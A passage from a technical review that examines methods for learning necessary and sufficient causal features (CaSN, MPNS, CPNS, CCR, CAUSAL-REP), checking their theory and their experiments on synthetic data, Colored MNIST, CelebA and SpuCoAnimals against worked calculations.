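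The minimum distance δ rules out trivial alternatives to z, since a tiny change would rarely change the prediction. Yang and colleagues justify it by assuming that representations of examples with different labels are always more than δ apart. But representations of examples with the same label can also be more than δ apart, as with a poodle and a greyhound both labeled "dog", so a change larger than δ need not change the label. In their image experiments, they set δ to 0.7 by default and penalize violations rather than strictly enforcing the constraint.

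With a linear classifier, an unrestricted second encoder could also leave M with no training signal for the first encoder. If w·z is positive, it stays positive however far z moves in the direction of w, so an alternative with the same prediction exists at every distance. The second encoder could therefore make M equal to 1 for any representation. In practice, it has limited capacity and, by default, one-tenth the first encoder's learning rate, so the effect of M depends on how far the second encoder's training gets.

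The KL term measures how far each encoder's output distribution is from a fixed distribution called the prior. For the first encoder, it limits how much information about the input z can carry. In the image experiments, the variance of z is fixed at 0.001, so the term changes only with the squared distance between the means of z and the prior. Keeping z near a fixed point also gives δ a stable scale, since the encoder could otherwise increase every distance by scaling up z. The objective as published pushes the second encoder's output distribution away from the prior, because the maximisation rewards a larger KL term.

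### Without the monotonicity term, CaSN is an information bottleneck

Removing M, the second encoder and the distance constraint leaves

minimise SF + λKL

Yang and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to an information bottleneck, a method that keeps information about the label and discards other information about the input. It maximises

I(Z; Y) − λI(X; Z)

where I(A; B), the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Their proof has three steps:

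1. A low prediction loss guarantees a certain amount of information about the label, and the KL term is an upper limit on the information about the input. Together they give a lower bound on the bottleneck objective.
2. By an earlier theorem, the representations that keep all the available information about the label with the least information about the input are the minimal sufficient statistics.
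3. Given a sufficient statistic Z, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. In symbols, X is independent of Y given Z.

The equivalence is loose for two reasons. The first step concerns a bound and uses a loss based on log probabilities instead of the error rate SF. The second step requires Z to keep all the information about the label, but the bottleneck can give up some of it for more compression. For instance, when λ is 1 or more, a constant representation is optimal because Z cannot contain more information about Y than about X.

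A larger problem is that the independence in step 3 does not establish causation. Yang and colleagues take it as the condition for exogeneity under one of their causal diagrams, but it is a property of the observed data, and the complete image, including the grass, also satisfies it. Making Z minimal removes only redundant information, so it does not remove a spurious feature that improves the prediction.

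In the pooled training data of the original Colored MNIST, the probability of label 1 is different for each of the four combinations of shape and colour (0.944, 0.654, 0.346 and 0.056). A sufficient statistic must therefore distinguish all four, so it has to keep colour. The next table gives the bottleneck objective for four possible representations:

| Representation keeps | Bits about the label | Bits about the input | Objective, λ = 0.01 | Objective, λ = 0.2 |
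|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Colour | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Shape and colour | 0.49 | 1.91 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

With a weak penalty, the best choice is to keep both features. Once λ exceeds about 0.11, it is better to drop shape, the causal feature, and keep only colour. Above 0.39, it is better to keep neither. No value of λ makes shape alone the best choice, because colour uses the same number of bits and is more informative.

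Adding M back does not solve this problem. M compares two predictions and never uses the label, so it can be as low for a classifier based on colour as for one based on shape.

The bottleneck can remove a spurious feature that adds nothing once the causal feature is known. In Wang and Jordan's simulation, for example, the minimal sufficient statistic is the cause Z₁ alone, without its noisy copy Z₂. But if the network can recover Z₁ only with errors, a sufficient statistic has to keep Z₂ as well.

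Yang and colleagues partly acknowledge this limit. They state that the independence condition fails when the invariant features contain only some of the input's information about the label. The original Colored MNIST is such a case, since colour carries information about the label errors. They also list anti-causal and confounded data among the cases their framework does not yet cover.

### Adding environment labels

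Proving that the representation excludes the spurious feature requires a further assumption. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives such a proof for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It assumes that environments differ only in how the spurious factor behaves, and that the learned representation is the same across environments. The proof first uses this invariance, rather than minimality, to show that the representation cannot depend on the spurious factor. It then uses minimal sufficiency to show that the representation keeps all of the causal factor.

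CaSN has two variants that use environment labels, each for a different causal diagram. CaSN(mmd) adds a penalty for differences in the distribution of Z across environments. CaSN(irm) adds the IRM penalty, which multiplies the classifier's output by a dummy factor of 1 and measures how much each environment's loss would change if that factor changed slightly. The penalty is zero when rescaling the output would not reduce the loss in any environment.

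If the labels in Colored MNIST are balanced, only the IRM condition separates colour from shape. Half of the digits then have each colour in both training environments, so a representation that keeps only colour has the same distribution in both, and CaSN(mmd) does not rule it out. The condition behind CaSN(irm) is that the relationship between Z and the label must be the same in every environment. Shape satisfies this condition, but colour violates it because it matches the label more often in one environment than in the other.

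Matching distributions can also discard a causal feature. If 70% of the photographs in one environment and 30% in another show dogs, any representation that identifies dogs perfectly must have different distributions in the two environments. The published penalty is also flawed because it adds up average distances between representations, including those from the same environment, so it is zero only if all representations are identical. The usual measure subtracts the distances within each environment, so it is zero when the distributions match.

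### The bound on test risk

Yang and colleagues also derive a bound that connects the PNS risk on test data to quantities they can measure in training. In the limit that they take, it simplifies to

test PNS risk ≤ κ(M + 2SF) + η

where M and SF are the training values. The factor κ is the largest ratio between how common an example is in the test data and how common it is in the training data. The last term, η, covers test examples that could never have occurred in training. It is the probability of such examples multiplied by the worst possible PNS risk on them.

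We can calculate the bound for the earlier example with dogs and cats. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of the training images and 50% of the test images. Mismatched images are then ten times as common in testing, so κ is 10. All four groups occur in training, so η is 0. If the alternative representation always reverses the prediction, M is 0 and the results are:

| | Background classifier | Object classifier |
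|---|---|---|
| Training error, SF | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Bound on test PNS risk | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Actual test PNS risk | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The bound holds for both classifiers but ranks them in the wrong order. κ is the same for every classifier, so the classifier with the lowest training value of M + 2SF always has the lowest bound. The theorem limits how badly a classifier can do after the shift, but minimising the bound does not favour classifiers that perform better on shifted data.

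If no mismatched images occur in training, η is no longer 0. The PNS risk is the sum of two probabilities, so it can be as high as 2, and if mismatched images make up half of the test set, η can be as high as 0.5 × 2 = 1. The training data cannot show how large η is, because η depends on how the classifier behaves on inputs missing from those data. Yang and colleagues state that they cannot optimise κ or η without access to the test domain, and they rely on the information-bottleneck theorem instead. If unlabelled test inputs are available, they can measure M on those inputs, since M does not require labels.

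A second bound concerns the difference between the error on a finite training set and the error on the full training distribution. It is the sum of the average KL term, a constant that is itself an upper limit on the expected KL term, and

ln(n/ε) / (4(n − 1))

where ε is the probability that the bound fails. With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.05, this last part is only 0.0003. But the bound does not divide the KL term by the number of examples, as bounds of this type usually do. An error rate can be wrong by at most 1, so a KL term above 1 makes the bound uninformative. With a variance of 0.001 and a standard normal prior, each entry of z would contribute about 3 or more.

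### Three adaptations

Later methods also require that the original features give the right prediction and the altered ones do not, but they alter the features in different ways.

#### MPNS: a second network for several kinds of input

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Seeking the Necessary and Sufficient Causal Features in Multimodal Representation Learning*, adapt PNS to data such as video clips with speech, images and sound. Their method, MPNS, starts from an existing model that divides the representation of each kind of input, or modality, into a part shared across modalities and a part specific to that modality. A second network with the same structure produces "complement" features from the same input. The loss for the shared part has three terms:

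- a prediction loss, which is low when the original features give the right label;
- a complement loss, which is low when the complement features give a different label;
- the product of these two losses, which is meant to encourage monotonicity.

For the modality-specific part, the third term instead rewards predictions that differ between one modality's original features and another's complement features. Chen and colleagues add these losses to those of the original model and discard the complement network after training.

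CaSN trains its second encoder to keep the prediction unchanged, but MPNS trains its complement network to change it. The MPNS test is weaker because, if the original features record grass, the complement features can record its absence, and every term of the loss can be low even if none of the features are causal.

MPNS needs several modalities with the same label, but no environment labels. Chen and colleagues assume that the part the modalities share is exogenous because nothing else in their causal diagram influences it. That assumption could easily fail. In a video filmed in a park, for example, the picture may show grass and the soundtrack may contain birdsong, so the modalities would share information about the setting whether or not it affects the label.

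#### CPNS: small changes towards another class

In class-incremental learning, a network learns new classes in stages and must still recognise the old ones. Some methods freeze the existing feature extractor at each stage and add a new branch. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, add a PNS penalty called CPNS to such methods. It creates each counterfactual in three steps:

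1. Find the competing class whose stored features are closest to those of the current example.
2. Starting from the original features, take three small gradient steps that balance two aims, staying close to the original and moving towards the competing class.
3. Keep the version with the best balance, which may be the unchanged original.

One version of the penalty compares the new classes with each other. The second version compares old classes with new ones and changes only the features from the new branch. This second version requires the frozen extractor and some stored examples of the old classes.

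The loss uses the margin m, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. If m is the margin with the original features and m̄ the margin with the altered ones, the loss is

[log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^(m̄))] / log 2

When m = 3, the loss is 0.14 if m̄ = −3 but 3.14 if m̄ = 2, because in the second case the altered features still give the true class. The second term therefore still provides a training signal after the original prediction becomes confident, which could counteract gradient starvation. But if the search returns the original features unchanged, m̄ equals m and the loss is lowest when the classifier is undecided.

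Zhang and colleagues define PNS explicitly for the predictions of a fixed classifier. They also correct the relationship that CaSN states inaccurately. If V is the probability that only the altered features give the right answer, then

PNS risk = 1 − PNS + V

For the grass classifier, PNS in this sense is 0.9 and V is 0.1, which gives the correct risk of 0.20. This result is valid for how the classifier responds to altered features, but the alteration moves all of the features towards another class, including any that record that class's usual background. If the other class is a seabird, the altered features may contain more water as well as a different beak, and the loss can't be used to tell which of them changed the prediction.

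#### CCR: removing one feature at a time

*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) applies PNS to the last layer of a text classifier. Its method, CCR, first trains the network by ERM with a penalty on correlations between the 128 or 150 features that enter the last layer. It then retrains only that layer. To form the counterfactual for each feature, CCR changes that feature to zero and leaves the others as they are.

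The first-stage penalty is meant to separate causal features from spurious ones. But if dogs and grass occur together in training, separate features for dogs and grass would be correlated, so the penalty discourages separating them.

In the second stage, the loss for each example is

(1/p̂) × [cross-entropy − λ × (1/h) Σⱼ log(PNS bound for feature j)]

where h is the number of features and p̂ is an estimate of how common the example's group is. The bound compares the predictions with and without feature j. Suppose the probability of the true label is 0.9 in both cases. Removing the feature has no effect, and Pearl's bound is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The formula that Zhou and Zhu print subtracts the probability of a wrong label instead, which gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This may be a misprint that does not affect their code, but the printed formula would reward features that make no difference.

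Even with Pearl's bound, the loss does not select causal features. It averages logarithms, so doubling one feature's bound from 0.01 to 0.02 improves the loss as much as doubling another's from 0.3 to 0.6. Training therefore pushes the last layer to make some use of every feature. This could weaken a dominant shortcut, but it could also increase reliance on spurious features that the network had barely used.

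The weight 1/p̂ may do more than the PNS term to reduce reliance on shortcuts. CCR has no group labels for the training data, so it divides each class into examples that the first-stage network classified correctly and examples that it misclassified. It then gives each group the same total weight. If the first-stage network followed colour perfectly on the original Colored MNIST, its errors would be the 15% of examples in which colour and label disagree. After weighting, colour would match the label in half of the data and shape would still match it in 75%, so the best classifier would follow shape. The first network's errors would then provide the evidence that colour is spurious, without the PNS term.

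## Experiments on synthetic data with adjustable spurious strength

Yang and colleagues used synthetic data to find out what CaSN encodes, and Chen and colleagues adapted their design to test MPNS. Both groups examined the representation and left the spurious correlation intact. Wang and Jordan ran a simpler experiment, in which they weakened the correlation at test time and scored the predictions.

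### The generator

In the generator of Yang and colleagues, each example starts with a cause that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is a copy of the cause, flipped in 15% of examples, so a classifier that knows the cause exactly is right 85% of the time. Three other features also derive from the cause:

- The "sufficient and unnecessary" feature is 1 whenever the cause is 1. When the cause is 0, it is still 1 with probability 0.1.
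- The "insufficient and necessary" feature is 0 whenever the cause is 0. When the cause is 1, it is 1 with probability 0.9.
- The spurious vector has five entries, each equal to s × cause + (1 − s) × noise, where the noise is standard normal.

The experiments use spurious strengths s of 0.1 and 0.7. The generator builds each 20-number input by repeating each binary feature five times, appending the spurious vector and adding more noise, N(0, 0.3). According to the printed formula, it then replaces each number t with (t − 0.5)² if t is positive and 0 otherwise, and applies a sigmoid function, which gives values from 0.5 to 1. There are 20,000 training examples and 500 evaluation examples, all from one environment.

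The two intermediate features have their names the wrong way round. A sufficient feature should guarantee the cause when it is present, and a necessary one should rule the cause out when it is absent. The formulas give these label frequencies:

| Feature | Label is 1 when feature is 1 | Label is 0 when feature is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 85% | 85% |
| "Sufficient and unnecessary" | 79% | 85% |
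| "Insufficient and necessary" | 85% | 79% |

The feature called sufficient is therefore the less sufficient of the two. The names below follow the paper, shortened to "sufficient-only" and "necessary-only".

In this generator, neither the sufficient-only feature nor the necessary-only feature affects the label. Both are noisy copies of the cause, like Z₂ in Wang and Jordan's simulation. Yang and colleagues nevertheless treat them as causes. They define intervening on the sufficient-only feature as drawing the cause from the values that usually accompany that feature, and prove that the feature is exogenous under this definition. The same proof would work for the spurious vector, which is also a noisy function of the cause. The data therefore contain one causal feature and three that are only correlated with the label, so a high score for the sufficient-only or necessary-only feature doesn't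 mean the method has learned a cause.

### What CaSN encoded

Yang and colleagues measured the distance correlation between the learned representation and each feature. With the minimum distance δ set to 1.1 and s = 0.1, it was 0.90 for the cause, 0.65 for the sufficient-only feature, 0.67 for the necessary-only feature and 0.13 for the spurious vector. At s = 0.7, it was 0.91 for the cause and 0.37 for the spurious vector. They conclude that CaSN picks up some spurious information when the correlation is strong but still finds the cause.

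The second half of that conclusion is reasonable. The first half does not follow, because raising s makes the spurious vector itself more like the cause. The ordinary correlation between the cause and one spurious entry is

0.5s / √(0.25s² + (1 − s)²)

which is 0.06 at s = 0.1 and 0.76 at s = 0.7. A representation that held the cause and nothing else would inherit this correlation.

When the cause is binary and the representation contains no information about the spurious vector beyond what the cause provides, the representation's distance correlation with the spurious vector equals its distance correlation with the cause times the cause's distance correlation with the spurious vector. The second factor depends on whether the vector's five entries share one noise value or each have their own, which the formula for generating the vector does not specify.

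| | s = 0.1 | s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from the cause alone, shared noise | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Expected from the cause alone, separate noise | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Reported for CaSN | 0.13 | 0.37 |

At s = 0.1, most of the difference comes from the small evaluation set. With 500 examples, the upward bias of distance correlation raises the expected value from 0.07 to roughly 0.12, so a representation of the cause alone would produce a value close to the reported 0.13.

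The distance correlation of 0.37 with the spurious vector at s = 0.7 is harder to explain because it is too low. With separate noise it is impossible, because a representation with a distance correlation of 0.91 with the cause must have one of at least 0.66 with the spurious vector. With shared noise it is possible only if the representation offsets the part of the spurious vector that follows the cause. The figures for the sufficient-only and necessary-only features are also low, since a representation of the cause alone would score 0.81 on both.

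The code may differ from the published formulas, or the measure may not be the standard distance correlation. Yang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both cite a 1995 paper on genetic algorithms for the measure, but that paper concerns a different statistic with a similar name. The printed transformation also looks incomplete, because the appendix defines a second function, for negative values of t, that the formula never uses. If the formula was meant to multiply the two functions, the product would be 0 for every t and the input would contain no information. Until someone checks the code, the ranking of the features is more informative than the size of the numbers.

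### Whether the test is difficult

Even if we accept the figures, ordinary training might do just as well on these data. The input contains five noisy copies of the cause. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the two values of the cause are 3.3 standard deviations apart in each copy before the transformation. In each spurious entry at s = 0.7, the two values are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. The cause is therefore both more available and more predictive than the spurious feature.

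The transformation does little to hide the cause. When the cause is 0, about half of its copies fall below zero, and the formula turns these into exactly 0.5. When the cause is 1, almost none fall below zero. So the rule "the cause is 0 if any of its five transformed copies equals 0.5" is right in about 98% of examples.

At s = 0.1, the best classifier that uses only the spurious vector would predict the label with about 53% accuracy. At s = 0.7, it would reach 76% with shared noise and almost 85% with separate noise, so the vector is a useful shortcut only in this setting. Raising s also shrinks the noise, which reduces the standard deviation of each spurious entry from 0.90 to 0.46. Comparing the two settings therefore mixes the effect of the spurious feature's correlation with the effect of its scale.

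Yang and colleagues write that CaSN does better than "other methods" in this experiment, but the only comparison they name in the appendix is a version of CaSN with parts removed. They do not name the obvious baseline, which is the same network trained by ERM. They also report no accuracy on data in which the spurious correlation is weaker, absent or reversed, so the experiment does not measure how much the model relies on spurious features.

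Reducing δ from 1.1 to 0.1 lowered CaSN's scores. The CaSN paper presents this as support for its assumption that representations with different labels are well separated. But distance correlation also depends on the relative scale of the entries, so a change of scale could have a similar effect.

### What the ablation separates

Yang and colleagues compared the full method with CaSN(-m), which omits the monotonicity term, at s = 0.7 over five runs. Without the term, the representation still correlated more with the cause and its two variants than with the spurious vector. However, only the full method's representation reliably correlated more with the cause than with the sufficient-only feature.

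This result shows fairly precisely what the PNS part contributes. Without it, CaSN(-m) is in effect an information bottleneck. A bottleneck is enough to favour the cause here, unlike in the original Colored MNIST, because the spurious vector adds no information about the label once the cause is known.

The monotonicity term seems mainly to help separate the cause from the sufficient-only feature, which is nearly a copy of it. The two differ in just 5% of examples, and a classifier that used the sufficient-only feature would be right 81.5% of the time instead of 85%. Separating them improves precision, but the experiment offers little evidence that the term also removes shortcuts.

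Even this modest role for the monotonicity term is uncertain, because CaSN(-m) also drops the distance constraint. The lower scores at δ = 0.1 suggest that the constraint matters. Testing a version that removed the monotonicity term but kept the constraint would separate their effects.

### MPNS on a two-input version

The closest work to a replication is by Chen and colleagues, but it tests MPNS instead of CaSN and is not independent, because Mengyue Yang is an author of both papers. They repeat each feature seven times, with three copies going to both inputs, two only to the first and two only to the second. They use 15,000 training examples and 5,000 evaluation examples at each of five spurious strengths. The baseline is a plain network with the same encoders, trained only to predict the label from both inputs together.

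The table gives distance correlations, with the plain network first and MPNS second:

| s | Cause, input 1 | Spurious, input 1 | Cause, input 2 | Spurious, input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 → 0.658 | 0.269 → 0.273 | 0.492 → 0.628 | 0.291 → 0.343 |
| 0.1 | 0.590 → 0.675 | 0.282 → 0.285 | 0.487 → 0.629 | 0.297 → 0.339 |
| 0.3 | 0.591 → 0.631 | 0.302 → 0.302 | 0.492 → 0.612 | 0.325 → 0.367 |
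| 0.5 | 0.593 → 0.650 | 0.327 → 0.342 | 0.472 → 0.601 | 0.335 → 0.388 |
| 0.7 | 0.594 → 0.651 | 0.326 → 0.338 | 0.475 → 0.626 | 0.345 → 0.425 |

MPNS raises the correlation with the cause in every case, by about 0.06 on average for the first input and 0.14 for the second. It never lowers the correlation with the spurious variable, and raises that correlation by 0.04 to 0.08 for the second input. Chen and colleagues call the method robust because the gain in correlation with the cause persists as s increases.

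MPNS raises the spurious correlation even at s = 0, where the spurious variable is noise unrelated to the cause or the label. The plain network scores 0.291 on the second input and MPNS scores 0.343, while a representation of the cause alone would score close to 0. When the spurious variable is correlated with the cause, part of the rise could occur because the representation follows the cause more closely, but this can't explain the rise at s = 0. If the measure is sound, MPNS made this representation encode more of an irrelevant variable. MPNS is meant to keep only necessary and sufficient causes, so one would hope for the opposite result, although the representation need not use that variable when predicting.

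The gain for the cause may also have little to do with PNS. The plain network only has to predict the label from both inputs combined, so it can rely on one and neglect the other. MPNS adds losses that require each part of each input's representation to predict the label by itself. Those losses alone would push both representations towards the cause, and the gain is largest for the second input, which the plain network encodes less well. A fair baseline would include these losses but leave out the complement features.

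Chen and colleagues tested a version without the constraint terms. It kept about a sixth of the gain for the first input and half for the second, so the constraints appear to contribute. As with CaSN, much of the change is a shift between the cause and its near-copies. For the first input, the plain network correlates most with the sufficient-only feature at all five spurious strengths, while MPNS correlates most with the cause at four of them. The tables don't report variation between runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

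The published description is not sufficient to reproduce these data either. The mixing function is

β × max(t − α, 0) × min(t + α, 0)

with α equal to 0.8 for one input and 1 for the other. The first factor is non-zero only when t is above α, and the second only when t is below −α. Their product is 0 for every t, so every example would have the same input and no network could learn anything from it. The code must have used a different function.

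### Five correlated features and a weaker correlation at test

Wang and Jordan tested CAUSAL-REP on a regression problem with two core features, which determine the label, and three spurious ones. In training, every pair of features has a correlation of 0.95 before the generator adds noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 for the core features and 0.3 for the spurious ones. The label is then

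Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + noise

where X₁ and X₂ are the core features, the coefficients are random numbers between 0 and 10, and the label noise has variance 1.

In the test data, the correlation before noise falls to 0.5. After noise is added, the correlation between a core feature and a spurious one is about 0.84 in training and 0.22 at test. The journal version describes the relationship between the spurious features and the label at test as the "exact opposite" of the one in training, but under these formulas the relationship is weaker and still positive. The 2022 preprint by Wang and Jordan more accurately describes the features as no longer highly correlated at test.

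This design improves on the CaSN experiment by scoring predictions after the correlation has changed and by comparing the method with both ordinary linear regression and an oracle, a regression that receives only the core features. The measure is R², the share of the label's variance that the predictions explain. A bar chart shows that CAUSAL-REP scored higher than ordinary regression and close to the oracle.

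Ordinary regression did noticeably worse, which is puzzling because it should have no trouble with the data as described. The label depends on the same noisy X₁ and X₂ that the regression uses as inputs, so the correct weights for the spurious features are exactly zero, and the least squares estimates approach zero as the sample grows. The strong correlations make the estimates only slightly less precise. With 100 training examples, ordinary regression's average squared error at test would be about 0.03 higher than the oracle's, on top of an unavoidable error of 1.

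Perhaps the label in the code depends on the core features before the noise. The spurious features would then be useful in training, because they provide extra and less noisy readings of what all five share. If the two coefficients are equal, ordinary regression would put about half of its weight on the spurious features. At test, however, the oracle would then explain about 8% of the variance that the core features produce, compared with 51% for ordinary regression, which is the reverse of the reported order. A very small training set could explain the published ranking, as could some other difference between the code and the formulas.

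The noise levels may also help CAUSAL-REP for a reason unrelated to causation. One of its penalties discourages features that the common cause C explains well. If C is the component that all five features share, it explains 82% of the variance in a core feature and 87% in a spurious one, because the core features received more noise. The penalty therefore favours the core features regardless of the labels. Swapping the two noise levels would show how much of the advantage comes from this difference in noise.

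### An intervention that would measure reliance

The generator of Yang and colleagues makes a direct test easy, because whoever runs it controls every variable. After training at s = 0.7, one would take each evaluation example and replace the spurious vector

s × cause + (1 − s) × noise

with

s × (1 − cause) + (1 − s) × noise

while keeping the label, the other features and every noise value the same. Both versions would then pass through the same transformation and the same trained network. The share of predictions that change is the network's reliance on the spurious vector. With separate noise for each spurious entry, the two extreme cases would be:

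| Classifier uses | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, spurious vector reversed | Predictions that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cause | 85% | 85% | 0% |
| Only the spurious vector | 85% | 15% | 99% |

Accuracy on the original data cannot distinguish these classifiers, but the reversal separates them completely. The same procedure works for the sufficient-only and necessary-only features, which also do not affect the label. To measure what the representation encodes, one could instead generate the spurious vector from an independent coin toss in the evaluation data. A representation of the cause alone would then have a distance correlation near zero with that vector, and a clearly higher value would mean that the representation encodes spurious information.

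The comparison should include ERM with the same architecture, CaSN, and two versions of CaSN, one without the monotonicity term and one without the distance constraint. It would be informative only if ERM relied on the spurious vector, which it may not do when the input contains five clear copies of the cause. Supplying a single, noisier copy would make the cause harder to extract, and so would splitting the cause into two bits that the network has to combine, as in Spurious XOR.

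## Experiments on images, text and other real data

In several tests of PNS methods on real photographs and reviews, researchers varied how often a known spurious feature appeared with the label. In others, they simply trained on one dataset and measured accuracy on another, so a gain could have many causes besides less reliance on a spurious feature.

### Colored MNIST

CAUSAL-REP and CaSN produced opposite results on datasets called Colored MNIST. Wang and Jordan tested CAUSAL-REP on only the digits 3 and 8, coloured red or green, and reversed the link between colour and digit in the test images. They compared it with the last hidden layer of an ordinary network and with a representation from a variational autoencoder (VAE), the kind of factor model that CAUSAL-REP uses to estimate the common cause C. CAUSAL-REP's accuracy stayed close to 75%, the highest possible given the label errors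 in their data, at every strength of the spurious link between colour and digit. The accuracy of the other two representations fell quickly as that link grew stronger.

Yang and colleagues used the version in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed software, which follows the original construction. With the reversed colours as the test environment, CaSN scored 10.3% and ERM 10.0%. By the earlier conversion formula, CaSN's score means that it followed shape in about 0.5% of the images where shape and colour disagreed.

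The two datasets differ in what the colour depends on, which changes how useful it is in training. The figures for CAUSAL-REP below assume that colour matches the digit in 90% of the training images:

| | CAUSAL-REP's test | CaSN's test |
|---|---|---|
| Colour depends on | the digit | the final label, including its errors |
| Training accuracy, shape only | 75% | 75% |
| Training accuracy, colour only | 70% | 85% |
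| Test accuracy, shape only | 75% | 75% |
| Test accuracy, colour only | 30% | 10% |
| Reported test accuracy | close to 75% | 10.3% |

In Wang and Jordan's version, shape is the better predictor even in training, and colour adds nothing once the shape is known. A classifier that ignores colour therefore has the lowest expected error on new data from the training distribution. The ordinary network relied on colour anyway, probably because colour is easier to extract. The experiment shows that CAUSAL-REP can avoid a spurious feature that is easier to extract but less predictive. In the CaSN experiment, the spurious feature was also more predictive, and ignoring it would have lowered the best possible training accuracy from 85% to 75%. As the earlier calculations showed, even an exact PNS bound can rank colour above shape in that version.

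Model selection adds to the difference. Yang and colleagues chose CaSN's settings by accuracy on validation data from the training environments, where a colour classifier beats a shape classifier by 10 points. In Wang and Jordan's version, the same rule would favour shape by 5 points. Wang and Jordan do not explain in their description of the experiment how they set the strength of CAUSAL-REP's penalties, but ordinary validation would not have favoured colour.

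The baselines also differ. Wang and Jordan ran two comparison methods themselves, neither designed to resist spurious correlations. Yang and colleagues copied the scores of eight methods from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, including several designed for changing environments, and all eight scored between 9.8% and 10.2% with reversed colours. CaSN's lead over them is no larger than its standard error of 0.3 points. Its settings were also selected from 40 random options, compared with 20 for the copied methods.

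Yang and colleagues also report averages over three choices of test environment, 52.2% for CaSN and 51.5% for ERM. Only the environment with reversed colours tests reliance on the shortcut. When either of the others is used for testing, the training data include the reversed one, so colour matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training images and barely helps predict it. Even CaSN's lead in the average is uncertain, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, as quoted earlier, report an ERM average of 52.0%.

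Neither paper tests its method on the other's version. Results on the original version would also be informative for CaSN(irm), the variant whose penalty can distinguish colour from shape. However, Yang and colleagues list only one CaSN result for Colored MNIST and do not identify it as CaSN(irm).

CAUSAL-REP's success may also be due more to the penalty on features that C explains than to PNS. The penalty would discourage the use of colour if C captured colour, and C probably did, because a classifier trained on the VAE's representation relied on colour. Wang and Jordan found that changing the number of hidden values in the VAE made little difference, but they did not test the penalty without the PNS bound.

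Wang and Jordan also tested the version of CAUSAL-REP for unlabelled data, on digits whose colour and position were both correlated with the digit. It did better than the baselines when the spurious correlation was high. One baseline was contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image. When the copies differed only in position, this baseline's accuracy fell once the correlation exceeded 0.7, because nothing in the training discouraged the network from using colour. But they fitted the final classifier on labelled data in which the spurious features no longer predicted the digit. The experiment therefore measures whether the representation encodes the digit, and provides little evidence about whether a classifier trained on the biased data would rely on colour.

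### Photographs of faces and animals

For CelebA, the collection of celebrity faces, Wang and Jordan paired a target attribute with a spurious one. They selected 5,000 training and 5,000 test photographs so that the two attributes were strongly correlated in training but not in testing. The last three columns give test accuracy in per cent:

| Target | Spurious attribute | Correlation in training | Correlation in test | CAUSAL-REP | Plain network | VAE |
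|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arched eyebrows | Bags under eyes | 0.78 | −0.80 | 53.9 | 51.4 | 49.9 |
| Arched eyebrows | Earrings | 0.80 | −0.79 | 52.1 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Attractive | Necklace | 0.79 | −0.79 | 53.7 | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| Black hair | Open mouth | 0.79 | −0.80 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 50.5 |
| Moustache | Black hair | 0.76 | −0.78 | 52.5 | 51.2 | 54.0 |
| Goatee | Male | 0.89 | 0.05 | 72.8 | 56.6 | 86.7 |
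| Moustache | Male | 0.89 | 0.09 | 78.7 | 55.5 | 85.5 |

CAUSAL-REP beat the plain network on all seven pairs, so it probably does perform better. But in the first five rows its lead is only 1.3 to 3.2 points, which is often smaller than the reported variation. For eyebrows and bags under the eyes, for example, the variation is 3.6 points for CAUSAL-REP and 2.9 for the plain network.

The scores near 50% are also hard to interpret. If both attributes are balanced, a classifier that follows only the spurious attribute would score about 10% when the correlation is −0.8, so the plain network did not rely on that attribute alone. It may have used both attributes or been close to guessing, because arched eyebrows are difficult to recognise from a few thousand photographs. The published comparison does not include accuracy on test photographs with the training correlation, which would help to distinguish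 these explanations.

The VAE representation did better than CAUSAL-REP on the two pairs in which sex was the spurious attribute. Wang and Jordan attribute this to a failure of positivity, since only men in their data have goatees or moustaches. The composition of the test set could also explain it. If g is the share of photographs with a goatee, m is the share of men, and every goatee belongs to a man, then

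correlation² = [g/(1 − g)] × [(1 − m)/m]

For a test correlation of 0.053, the right side must equal 0.0028, so if half of the photographs show men, only about 0.3% can show a goatee, and a classifier that always answers "no goatee" would be right 99.7% of the time. If half show a goatee, almost all the photographs must show men. The scores for these two pairs are therefore hard to compare without knowing how common each label was. The VAE's large variation, 16.5 points for goatees and 21.2 for moustaches, is another reason for caution. The VAE also beat CAUSAL-REP on moustaches and black hair, where the training correlation was only 0.76.

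Yang and colleagues tested CaSN on SpuCoAnimals, a set of photographs with four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Each class usually appears with a particular background, and the combinations of animal and background form eight groups. The researchers trained one version without group labels and another that used the labels to sample every group equally often, a procedure called group balancing.

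| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.3 ± 4.1% | 8.3 ± 1.3% |
| CaSN | 84.3 ± 0.6% | 9.7 ± 2.7% |
| Group balancing | 49.9 ± 1.4% | 41.1 ± 2.7% |
| CaSN with group balancing | 50.5 ± 7.6% | 42.0 ± 0.8% |

Random guessing among four classes would score 25% in every group, so worst-group scores below 10% suggest that something in those images, most likely the background, misled both ERM and CaSN. CaSN raised worst-group accuracy by 1.4 points without group labels and by 0.9 with them, which is within the variation over its four runs. Balancing the groups, which requires knowing which images break the correlation, raised ERM's score by almost 33 points, far more than the PNS objective did.

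Average accuracy improved more, by about 4 points, but most images in an unbalanced test set have the usual background, so a classifier could achieve the same gain by relying on backgrounds more skilfully. Yang and colleagues took the baseline scores from the dataset's creators, so differences in training could also account for some of the gap.

### Reviews with injected words

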